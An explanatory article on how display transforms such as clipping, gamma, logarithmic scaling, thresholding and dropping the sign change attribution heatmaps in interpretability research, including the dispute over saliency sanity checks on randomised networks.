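# Disclosing display transforms in interpretability visualisations

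## What happens between a model's numbers and the picture?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training to fit examples. A neural network that classifies images takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". Nobody can read the reasons for a score directly from the adjusted numbers, so researchers compute further numbers that bear on those reasons. Most people see these further numbers only as pictures.

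An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input (a pixel, a word) contributed to the model's output, according to a particular method. Methods differ in how they calculate it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes one of the oldest methods for images, which takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$. The derivative measures how much the score for class $c$ would change if that pixel value rose slightly, and it is positive if the score would go up and negative if it would go down. Some other methods change parts of the image and record how the score changes. Others compare the image with a neutral reference, such as a plain grey image, and divide the difference in score among the pixels.

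A heatmap uses colour or brightness to represent attributions or other values. A heatmap that marks the pixels that mattered to a classification is often called a saliency map. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a pixel-level method yields 150,528 attributions, one for each pixel in each of the three colour channels (red, green and blue), and a heatmap lets a person take them in at a glance. A feature visualisation shows what a neuron (one of the network's small computing units) or a learned feature responds to in general. Researchers make one by optimising an artificial image until the response is strong, or by collecting real examples that produce a strong response.

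People use these pictures partly to improve models. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argued that without some insight into how networks work, building better ones is trial and error. The pictures can also show that a model relies on the wrong thing. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (2019), Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues made a heatmap for a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The heatmap highlighted a notch in the photograph, which is not a sign of the disease. They suspected that certain makes of camera had supplied a disproportionate share of some types of case, and that the network had learned to use the notch.

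The other audience is experts who make decisions, such as doctors who use a model's output to help with a diagnosis. The range of uses is still growing. *GeoXplain* (2026) draws weather models' attributions on a map of the globe, and *Expresso-AI* (2026) draws attributions over video of people being assessed for depression.

In nearly all these cases, the person sees the picture but not the numbers. A display transform is any operation applied to the values between computing and showing them. In *SmoothGrad*, a 2017 paper on reducing visual noise in heatmaps, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues gave an early warning that finding the right mapping from values to colours is "surprisingly nuanced, and can have a large effect on the resulting impression".

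### The display chain

Suppose a method has produced one attribution $R_i$ for each colour channel of each pixel. Turning these attributions into a printed heatmap takes up to eight steps. Few figures use all eight, and the order varies.

1. Combine the colour channels into one value per pixel, for instance by adding them: $a = R_1 + R_2 + R_3$.
2. Keep the sign, or drop it by taking the absolute value $|a|$, or keep only the positive part, $\max(a, 0)$.
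3. Clip: set all values beyond a threshold $t$ equal to that threshold, $\min(a, t)$.
4. Normalise: rescale the values to a fixed range such as 0 to 1, for instance $a / \max|a|$.
5. Apply a root or a logarithm: $a^{\gamma}$ or $\log a$.
6. Apply a colour map, the rule that assigns a colour to each scaled value.
7. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, if the method works on a coarser grid.
8. Overlay it on the image with opacity $\alpha$: $\alpha \cdot \text{heatmap} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{image}$.

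Combining the channels into one value per pixel can remove the sign of an attribution. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, worked with networks that detect damage in barley grains and described four ways to combine channels: the mean, the maximum, the maximum of the absolute values, and a norm, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i^2}$, where $C$ is the number of channels. If one pixel has channel attributions of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and another has the same values with every sign reversed, their means are 0.07 and −0.07. But both pixels get 0.6 under the maximum of absolute values and 0.45 under the norm, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look identical. Simonyan and colleagues used the maximum of absolute values in their definition of a saliency map.

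The order of steps also affects the result. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, adds the channels first and then, by default, takes the absolute value. An example in *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another such library, takes absolute values first and then adds them. For the pixel above, Captum's order gives 0.2 and the Zennit example's order gives 1.2. The caption "absolute values, summed over channels" could describe either.

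A few extreme values can use up the whole colour range and leave the rest of the picture nearly black. This reduces what Sundararajan and colleagues call coverage, here meaning the share of the total attribution that is visible in the picture. Clipping limits the effect by setting every value above a threshold to the threshold itself. The threshold is usually a percentile. Smilkov and colleagues found the 99th sufficient, which gives the top 1% of pixels the same value. Captum's default of 2% instead refers to a share of the total attribution. The code sorts the values, adds them up from the smallest, and sets the threshold where the running sum reaches 98% of the total. If the largest value exceeds 2% of the total, it becomes the threshold and nothing is clipped.

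Normalisation needs limits, and someone has to choose where these come from. A per-image scale normalises each picture by its own extremes, while a shared scale uses the same limits for all of them. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) folds clipping and a shared scale into one formula. It pools the attributions $u$ from a whole set of images, takes two percentiles $P_1$ and $P_2$ of the pool, sends everything below $P_1$ to 0 and everything above $P_2$ to 1, and maps the values in between by

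$$\frac{u - P_1}{P_2 - P_1}.$$

Using the minimum and maximum instead of the percentiles gives the common min–max normalisation. On signed data, this can move zero away from the middle of the colour scale. In an example from Zennit's documentation, values range from −0.5 to 1, so zero maps to one third, while white in a blue-white-red colour map is at one half. Pixels with no attribution turn pale blue, and the map looks mostly negative when it is not. Dividing by the largest absolute value and centring the result on one half avoids this.

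Raising scaled values to a fixed power is known as gamma, after the symbol for the exponent. A power below 1 brightens weak values. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.5. For signed data, the power is applied to the magnitude and the sign is then restored. Hofmann (2023) set the default gamma to 0.2 in *visualize_heatmap*, a tool for heatmaps over brain scans. A logarithm also lifts weak values relative to strong ones, but it is defined only for positive numbers, so zeros and negative values need separate treatment.

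The colour map then turns each scaled value into a colour. *Colormap Normalization*, from the documentation of the widely used Python plotting library Matplotlib, describes scaling and colour lookup as separate steps. The software first normalises the data to the range 0 to 1, linearly by default, and then looks up the colour. A diverging colour map has a neutral colour for zero and two hues for the two signs, while a sequential one runs in one direction, such as from pale to dark. GeoXplain chooses between them automatically, giving signed data a diverging map centred at zero. A colour bar is a strip beside the figure that shows which value each colour stands for.

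Enlarging a map blends neighbouring values to fill in ones that the method never computed. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on attributions for image models that process an image as a grid of patches, lists all its display steps in order: removing negative values, dividing by the 99th percentile, enlarging to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation (a smooth way of blending), and clipping to the range 0 to 1. Because clipping comes after enlargement, it also corrects any values that the blending pushed outside that range.

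The boundary between method and display is not always obvious. Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a coarse map of important regions, drops negative values as part of its definition. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists the scaling to 0–1, the enlargement and the overlay as a separate last step, "for visualization". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), another textbook, also treats normalisation as an additional step in CAM, the older method from which Grad-CAM takes its name, and notes that unclipped outliers in the raw scores can make the displayed map unfaithful to them. The distinction depends on whether an operation belongs to the published definition of the attribution or comes afterwards. But the same operations can also affect results that nobody views as pictures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and min–max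 normalises every map before computing its evaluation scores, because the methods differ in scale and in whether they produce signed values.

### Ratios, order and the way back

A linear display transform multiplies every value by the same constant, so it preserves the ratios between values. Nonlinear transforms, such as clipping, absolute value, gamma and logarithm, do not. Min–max normalisation is a borderline case. Plotting libraries label it linear because its graph is a straight line, and it preserves the ratios between differences. But it also subtracts the minimum from every value, so it preserves the ratios between the values themselves only when the minimum is zero. For example, 2, 4 and 10 become 0, 0.25 and 1, which no longer shows that the second value was twice the first.

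Three properties describe a transform more precisely than the word "nonlinear" does. A transform keeps ratios if a value twice as large as another is still twice as large afterwards. It keeps order if a larger value always stays strictly larger. It is reversible if a reader can calculate the original values from the transformed ones and the settings the author states.

| Step | Keeps ratios? | Keeps order? | Can a reader undo it? |
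|---|---|---|---|
| Combining channels | Does not apply (several values become one) | Does not apply | No |
| Absolute value | Between magnitudes only | No | No |
| Dropping negatives | Among positive values only | No, all negatives tie at zero | No |
| Clipping | Within the threshold only | No, all values beyond it tie | No |
| Dividing by the maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the maximum |
| Min–max normalisation | Only if the minimum is zero | Yes | Yes, given both limits |
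| Gamma | No | Yes | Yes, given the exponent |
| Logarithm | No | Yes, for positive values | Yes, given the base and any added constant |
| Colour map | Depends on the colours | Depends on the colours | Yes, given a colour bar in which no colour repeats |
| Enlarging with blending | No | No | In principle, given the original grid and the blending rule |
| Overlay | No | No | Only with the opacity and the original image |

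The properties a figure must preserve depend on the claim it supports. A figure showing that the model relied more on the animal than on the background must preserve the order of the attribution values, while one showing that it relied twice as much must preserve their ratios. Sundararajan and colleagues set the stricter standard, which they call graphical integrity, that a feature with twice the attribution should appear twice as bright. They concede that nobody can meet it exactly, because human perception of brightness is nonlinear.

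Gamma distorts ratios as much as any transform in the table, but it loses no information. TorchIO, a library for processing medical images, marks its gamma transform as invertible and reverses it by applying the power $1/\gamma$, which requires knowing $\gamma$. Clipping leaves most pixels in their true proportions but erases the differences among those beyond the threshold, so a single clipping step anywhere in the chain makes the whole chain irreversible. A caption can't restore those differences and can only give the threshold and the share of pixels beyond it.

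Some transforms preserve the order of values but take a lot of information to undo. To average heatmaps from several methods, Tětková and colleagues reshaped each map's values into a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This preserves the ranking of the pixels, but recovering the original values would require the original distribution rather than just an exponent. Even when a transform is reversible, saving the image can lose information. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour channel, so on a linear brightness scale any value below about 0.2% of the maximum rounds to zero.

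### Three reasons an explanation can mislead

Sundararajan and colleagues distinguish three reasons a heatmap can be confusing or misleading: the model may reason differently from a human, the attribution method may distort what the model does, and the visualisation may distort the attributions. Their paper takes the model and the method as given and addresses only the visualisation.

The distinction is hard to apply to a finished figure because all three cases can look the same. Suppose a heatmap over a retina photograph is dark over a haemorrhage. The network may have ignored the haemorrhage and relied on something else. It may have used the haemorrhage, but the attribution method missed it. Smilkov and colleagues describe how a feature can have a strong effect on the score overall but a tiny derivative at the image in question, so a gradient method gives it almost no attribution. Or the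 method may have given the haemorrhage substantial attribution, but a few extreme pixels elsewhere stretched the colour scale until the haemorrhage appeared black. A doctor would want to respond differently to each case, and only the first is a reason to distrust the model.

Attributions also lack a ground truth, as *Saliency Maps* points out, so there is usually no correct heatmap to compare a suspicious one with. Display faults are an exception, because the picture can be checked against the attributions themselves. Anyone who has the attributions can redraw the picture with other settings and see whether the dark patch fills in, without going back to the model or the method. A reader who has only the published figure cannot run that check, and without the display settings cannot tell whether it is worth asking for the attributions.

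## What do clipping, gamma and logarithmic scales do to the signal?

Attributions are hard to display because their values vary so widely. In a typical heatmap over a photograph, a few pixels have very large values, but most of the total attribution is spread across many pixels with small ones. Clipping, gamma and logarithmic scales all brighten the pixels with small values, but each distorts the picture differently.

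### How much of the attribution lies in the tail

Sundararajan and colleagues showed how a linear scale can hide much of the attribution, using a photograph of a fireboat spraying water. They computed attributions for the label "fireboat" with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a reference image (here plain black) into the photograph and adds up the derivatives along the way. They drew the positive attributions on a linear scale, with the largest at the full brightness of 255. The heatmap highlighted water jets on the left of the photograph, but the jets on the right and the boat stayed dark. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 pixels with the largest attributions, which held 7.7% of the total.

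The pattern held across 63 images and three methods: Integrated Gradients; Gradient × Image, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value; and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the derivatives. For all three, it took around 150,000 of the roughly one million pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image to account for 80% of the attribution. That is about one pixel in seven, whereas the linear picture shows about one in 2,000.

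When the pixels in the fireboat image were ranked from largest attribution to smallest, the running total reached 75% at a pixel whose attribution was about 1/25 of the largest. A linear scale gives that pixel a brightness of about 10, which looks black. Clipping at the 99th percentile cut the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels equally bright.

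The length of the tail depends on the data and the method. *Immersive Explainability* (2025) computed attributions for a robot that navigates by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and found that a few beams often held most of the attribution. A linear scale hides much less in a case like that. *READ* (2026), a paper on video models, measured the smallest share of cells (small blocks of the video in space and time) that hold half of the absolute attribution. The share was 1.9–2.8% for its own method, depending on the dataset, and 6.6–8.6% for MambaLRP, an existing method.

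Clipping at the 99th percentile therefore affects these two methods differently. It clips between about a third and a half of the cells that hold half the attribution for the more concentrated method, but only 12% to 15% of the equivalent cells for MambaLRP.

### Four values, four pictures

Suppose four parts of an image have attributions of 1.00, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01. The table gives their brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 under four display transforms.

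| Display | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 255 | 51 | 10 | 3 |
| Clipped at 0.20 | 255 | 255 | 51 | 13 |
| Square root (gamma of 0.5) | 255 | 114 | 51 | 26 |
| Logarithm, $\log(1+100x)/\log(101)$ | 255 | 168 | 89 | 38 |

The linear version keeps the proportions, but the two weakest parts are practically black, so a reader would conclude that only the other two mattered. The size of this error depends on how many pixels have each value. If the four values occur in 1, 5, 50 and 500 pixels respectively, their totals are 1, 1, 2 and 5, and the two dark groups hold 7/9 (78%) of the attribution.

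After clipping, the two strongest parts appear to have contributed equally, although one contributed five times as much as the other. The third part looks a fifth as strong as the strongest but is really a twenty-fifth as strong. Clipping doesn't change the ratios among the three weaker parts.

The square root keeps all four parts distinct and in order, but it shrinks the ratios between them. The strongest part looks a little over twice as strong as the second, instead of five times, and the weakest looks a tenth as strong as the strongest, instead of a hundredth. Gamma turns a ratio $r$ into $r^{\gamma}$, so a square root reduces a ratio of 25 to 5. Sundararajan and colleagues got the same reduction on the fireboat map by clipping, which gave the top 1% of pixels the same value instead of distorting every ratio.

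The logarithm compresses the range further. The second part looks two thirds as strong as the strongest, and the third looks about one third as strong as the strongest. It turns equal ratios into roughly equal steps, at least for values well above 0.01 in this formula. Brightness falls by 87 levels from 1.00 to 0.20 and by 79 from 0.20 to 0.04. A reader who takes brightness as proportional to attribution would see a gentle decline, although each part is a fifth as strong as the one before.

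A transform's settings matter as much as its type. The constant 100 in the logarithm is arbitrary. With a constant of 1, and the denominator adjusted to match, the weakest part gets a brightness of 4, which is close to the linear result. With 10,000 it gets 128, or half of full brightness. "Logarithmic scale" in a caption could mean either. Gamma settings matter too. At 0.2, the default in Hofmann's brain-scan tool, the weakest part gets a brightness of 102, so 1% of the maximum attribution appears at 40% of the maximum brightness. The effects of transforms also compound when they are combined. Clipping at 0.20 and then taking the square root gives 255, 255, 114 and 57, which has both the tie from clipping and the flattened ratios from the square root.

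### Where to clip

Smilkov and colleagues chose their cap, the 99th percentile, by eye. They had noticed that a few pixels have much higher gradients than the average, which other researchers had already exploited to build adversarial examples (images altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them). They warned that a map may end up "almost entirely black" without a cap, and capping made their maps look more coherent. The fireboat measurements, published two years later, quantified the benefit.

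Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) also used this recipe for every method they compared in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. They took absolute values, added the three colour channels, capped the result at the 99th percentile and scaled it to the range 0 to 1.

Other papers clip at different percentiles, and some also clip low values. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which uses medical data, caps values at the 99.9th percentile. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips values to the range between the 80th and 99th percentiles, then scales them to 0–1. Sundararajan and colleagues used the 30th and 95th percentiles for a retina photograph. The limits determine how many pixels can still differ from one another in the picture.

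| Source | Lower limit | Upper limit | Pixels between the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* | None | 99.9th percentile | 99.9% |
| Smilkov and colleagues; Singla and colleagues | None | 99th percentile | 99% |
| Sundararajan and colleagues, retina photograph | 30th percentile | 95th percentile | 65% |
| *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* | 80th percentile | 99th percentile | 19% |

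A lower limit exaggerates ratios, which is the opposite of gamma's effect. If the lower limit is 0.04 and the software subtracts it before scaling, attributions of 0.20 and 0.05 become proportional to 0.16 and 0.01, so their ratio rises from 4 to 16. The background looks clean and the remaining pixels stand out sharply, even if the original values declined gradually.

Captum's default outlier percentage of 2 refers to a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels, so it clips much less than it seems to. In the fireboat image, the top 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the total, so fewer than 130 pixels hold the top 2%. Clipping at the 99th percentile would affect about 10,000 pixels in an image of a million. Someone who replaces "99th percentile" with "outlier percentage 2" would therefore clip far fewer pixels, though they might expect to clip slightly more.

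Clipping can also change published scores. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* caps the attributions before both drawing and evaluating them. One of its scores is the share of the total attribution that falls outside the medically relevant region. If the value of 1.00 from the worked example lies inside the region and the other three lie outside, the share outside is 20%. Capping the values at 0.20 first raises it to 56%. A cap at the 99.9th percentile changes very few pixels, so the effect will usually be smaller, but those pixels have the highest attributions.

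### Hidden signal and amplified noise

A linear heatmap can leave out important features, as it did for the retina photograph. Specialists had diagnosed a severe stage of diabetic retinopathy, and the network had predicted the same. The linear heatmap missed many of the microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and haemorrhages, particularly at the lower right, and only faintly marked some abnormal small vessels that matter for the diagnosis. The clipped heatmap, drawn from the same attributions, highlighted these features. Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out the notch, the suspected sign of a fault in the training data, in the clipped version.

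Gamma and logarithmic scales brighten the weak values in a gradient map, which helps only if those values contain information. Smilkov and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that they always do. They moved in small steps from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. A weak value may therefore be an accident of the exact image. When ophthalmologists later compared linear and clipped retina maps, they complained more often that the clipped ones highlighted irrelevant features.

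Without a ground truth, it is usually impossible to tell how much of a tail is spurious. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) created a ground truth using about 45,000 brain scans. They trained networks to predict measurements that they had processed so that only one brain region carried information about each. Removing that region from the scans made the predictions almost worthless, which confirmed that attribution anywhere else was wrong. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network's layers, still produced widespread patterns far outside the target regions, often on both sides of the brain.

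That fault lies in the attribution method, and no display transform can repair it, but the display affects how much of it people see. A linear scale may hide weak spurious attribution, which makes the method look better than it is. A gamma of 0.2 would make that attribution visible across the brain, and a reader could mistake it for a real distributed effect. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their main scores by measuring the share of attribution inside the correct region, which does not depend on how bright the image looks.

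A method can also produce a less uneven map in the first place. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this possibility but left it aside. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant of Integrated Gradients that divides each change in the score among the pixels using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

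where $g_i$ is the derivative for pixel $i$. A small $\tau$ concentrates the attribution on the few pixels with the largest derivatives, and a large one spreads it almost evenly. To the eye, raising $\tau$ may resemble lowering gamma. But $\tau$ changes the attributions themselves, so it also changes any score computed from them, and researchers can test whether a given setting is better. Myana and colleagues found that agreement with object outlines peaked at an intermediate value of about 3.

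### Thresholding to a mask

The most extreme display transform is a binary mask, which shows every value above a threshold in one colour and hides the rest. With a threshold of 0.03, the values in the worked example become 255, 255, 255 and 0. A reader can't tell that the first value was 25 times the third, and would think that the fourth contributed nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.05 hides the third value as well, but the mask looks equally definite at either threshold.

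A threshold is especially hard to choose when the attribution has a long tail. A mask of the fireboat's top 500 pixels would look precise but cover only 7.7% of the attribution, while covering 80% typically takes about a seventh of the image. Readers therefore need to know both what share of the pixels a mask includes and what share of the attribution those pixels hold.

Sundararajan and colleagues used masks to draw outlines, which leave the photograph underneath visible. They set all nonzero attributions to 1, grouped neighbouring pixels into connected regions, ranked the regions by total attribution and drew borders around the top few. They also used two standard image-processing operations to fill small holes and remove stray specks. The result is easier to read, but they acknowledged that a model might rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case tidying the map would misrepresent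 the model.

Thresholding can also make noise look organised. If a threshold keeps the top 10% of pixels in a map of pure random noise, about 57% of the kept pixels touch at least one other, counting diagonals, because each has eight neighbours that could also pass. A reader may take the resulting clumps for features. *READ* shows that even a perfect score for connectedness proves little. It measured the share of selected cells with at least one selected neighbour, and a control map that marks the centre of every video, whatever the model or content, scored 1.00.

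Some figures replace the values with their ranks, which discards magnitudes but keeps the order. The four example values would get evenly spaced brightnesses of 255, 170, 85 and 0, and so would 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The maps in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a paper on classifiers for extremely large images, show each pixel's rank and colour only the top 10%. They therefore colour a tenth of the image whether the attribution is concentrated in a few pixels or nearly uniform. A reader can use them to find the highest-ranked pixels, but not to judge how much those pixels stand out.

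Dropping weak pixels makes almost any map look cleaner, so comparisons between methods need to control for it. Singla and colleagues did this for their own method, which produces sparse maps because it sets small values to exactly zero when computing attributions. They thresholded ordinary gradient maps to contain the same share of zeros. The gradient maps still looked noisier, which suggests that the missing pixels did not account for all of the improvement, although they judged this by eye.

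Thresholding can also make two methods look very different when they rank pixels about equally well. Myana and colleagues scaled each map to 0–1, turned it into masks at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and measured the overlap with the object's true outline. On one network, their method had an average overlap of 0.120 and an older method, IDGI, had 0.007. When they revealed pixels to the network in order of attribution and tracked its confidence, the two methods scored 0.693 and 0.692.

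The scaling probably explains much of this discrepancy. The test that reveals pixels depends only on their order, while the masks depend on how far each value lies below the maximum. IDGI weights pixels by the square of the derivative, which widens the gaps between their values. If a few values are far above the rest, nearly every other pixel falls below 0.05 and the masks are almost empty. Mask and outline agree on a similar share of pixels for both methods (0.696 for IDGI and 0.705 for the newer method), which is consistent with this explanation because an empty mask still matches the outline on all of the background. Clipping the maps before scaling them would enlarge the masks and could narrow the gap in overlap, without any change to the methods.

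A mask is more informative if researchers use it to analyse the original values. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025) studied networks that trace blood vessels in medical scans. It found a compact blob of positive attribution near the point under study in 99.7% of cases in one dataset and 94.6% in another. A filter strengthened the blobs and a threshold turned them into masks. The paper used the masks only to separate blob from background, and compared the average magnitude of the original attributions in each.

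## What disappears when a heatmap drops the sign?

Clipping and gamma change how large an attribution looks, while taking the absolute value keeps its size but removes its sign. A positive attribution means that, according to the method, part of the input raised the class score, and a negative one means that it lowered the score.

Suppose a network scores a photograph for the class "wolf", and a method divides the score among four regions: +3 for the muzzle, +1 for the ears, −3 for a collar and 0 for the grass. The total is 1 because the evidence for and against a wolf nearly cancels out. An absolute-value heatmap shows 3, 1, 3 and 0, so the collar seems to support the answer "wolf" as strongly as the muzzle does. Keeping only the positive values gives 3, 1, 0 and 0, which hides the collar. The absolute-value map still correctly shows which regions affected the score, but readers need to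 know that it doesn't show whether each region raised or lowered it.

Taking absolute values can also create patterns. Zennit's documentation includes a test image of ripples, with alternating positive and negative rings. Without the signs, all the rings have the same colour, and the image seems to contain about twice as many, with thin gaps where the values pass through zero.

### Photographs and digits

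Smilkov and colleagues argued that whether to drop a gradient's sign depends on the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggested this might be because the sign depends on context. Brightening a dark ball on a bright background would make it stand out less, so its gradient is negative, while a white ball on a dark background has a positive gradient. A network should recognise both balls, so the sign reflects colour and lighting more than evidence for or against "ball".

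However, the sign is worth keeping for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient consistently means that more white at that pixel would support the class.

This case for absolute values is weaker for methods such as Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference in score between the image and a reference image, because taking absolute values breaks that property. These methods also multiply gradients by pixel values or by differences from the reference, which adds a complication. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that if black has the value 0, a map made by multiplying with the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Pixels that are zero by construction became central to a dispute the following year.

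### The dispute over randomised networks

In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned about the classes, so a map that explains the trained network should change.

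They used 200 images each from ImageNet and MNIST and measured similarity by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite order. They reported that explanations from trained and randomised networks looked similar and were also similar by this measure. Guided Backpropagation's explanations did not change. Those from Integrated Gradients changed at first but then stayed very consistent as more layers were randomised. They suggested that the maps mostly reflect low-level features of the image, which even a random network picks up because of its architecture.

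If so, the fault lies in the attribution methods rather than the display. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued instead that the result for their method came from how Adebayo and colleagues had processed the maps. They reran the comparison on 50 randomly chosen MNIST digits, again randomising layers from the top, and measured the correlation in three ways.

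| Values compared | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels (the original measure) | Near 1.0 |
| Absolute values, without the black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The correlation near 1.0 came from the black background. With a black reference image, a black pixel does not differ from the reference, so Integrated Gradients gives it exactly zero whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Zero is the lowest possible absolute value, so all of these pixels tie for last place in both maps. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values are unrelated, the expected correlation in a large image is

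$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, which fits the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly found in a simulation. When 80% are zero, it gives 0.98. Any two networks' maps would therefore seem nearly identical.

The remaining 0.4 came from the digit itself. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness, and that brightness is the same for both networks. A bright pixel therefore tends to get a large value in both maps, even if the gradients are random. Here is an invented example with three pixels and two random networks.

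| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, network A | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gradient, network B | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Attribution, network A | 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.09 |
| Attribution, network B | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

Both networks rank the pixels from brightest to darkest by absolute value, but their signed rankings are exactly opposite. The exact reversal is a coincidence of these numbers. Over many pixels and random networks, the signed correlation averages zero, while the absolute correlation stays positive because both maps share the image's brightness. Sundararajan and Taly measured the absolute correlation for digits multiplied by random values and got 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.413 to 0.437. This is the baseline for their comparison, so a result of about 0.4 means that the maps had nothing in common beyond the image.

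Keeping the signs also stopped the black background pixels from raising the correlation, even though those pixels were still included. In a signed ranking, zero lies between the negative and positive values instead of at the bottom.

Dropping the sign also affected the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly redrew the maps with positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. As they randomised the network, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes, while those of the randomised networks looked disjointed.

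They also pointed out that scaling each map so that its minimum became 0 and its maximum 255 hid the total attribution. As they randomised the layers, the score for the original label dropped and the sum of the attributions approached zero, but the pictures stayed just as vivid. Their signed pictures had the same flaw, so they printed the sum under each one.

Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that this experiment had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy. They examined one method on one dataset, but thought the same problems might affect others. Their explanation for the correlation near 1.0 depends on images that are mostly black, so it can't account for similar maps on ordinary photographs, though the effect of shared brightness could explain those. They left open how viewers would interpret the differences between signed maps.

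### Signed and absolute maps side by side

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) addressed the objection in a longer NeurIPS paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They drew maps both as absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative, and calculated the Spearman correlation with and without the sign.

Some methods had the same result with or without the sign. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change however much of the network was random. In one example, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a trained network and a completely random one. This fault is in the method, so changing the display would not fix it.

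For Integrated Gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. This confirmed Sundararajan and Taly's main observation and extended it from digits to photographs.

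Sundararajan and Taly blamed the way the maps had been drawn, whereas Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people should not rely on looking at maps. The broader conclusion had some support, because the maps also scored as similar on two other measures that the paper calculated without taking absolute values. One compared local patterns of brightness, and the other compared the directions of edges.

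In a further experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the answers. The signs in the Integrated Gradients maps changed, but the shape of the digit was still clear. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. Restoring the signs therefore makes the difference visible, but a reader looking for the outline of an object may still overlook it.

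Their calibration tests also show that absolute values don't create rank correlation on their own. When they compared attribution maps with random noise, the average correlation stayed within 0.001 of zero, whether or not they kept the signs. For a correlation to appear, the maps must already share something, which in this dispute was the image. Adebayo and colleagues agreed on this mechanism. They multiplied a fixed input by different random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated the result, especially when most of the input was zero.

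They were less persuaded about scaling. They normalised every map to the range −1 to 1 and acknowledged that this hides the total, but argued that it would not affect how people see the pictures. Neither group tested its view on readers.

### Later re-examinations

Random weights disrupt the sign of an attribution more easily than its size. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, but a strongly active part of the network still tends to contribute a lot in one direction or the other. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large. By the paper's formula, the smaller activations have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomisation.

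When Binder and colleagues randomised an image network above its twelfth layer, the maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, but not grass or the surface of a lake. The untouched lower layers barely respond to these uniform areas, so a faithful map should still leave them unhighlighted. Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is therefore correct. Binder and colleagues warned that the randomisation test is particularly misleading when it uses absolute values.

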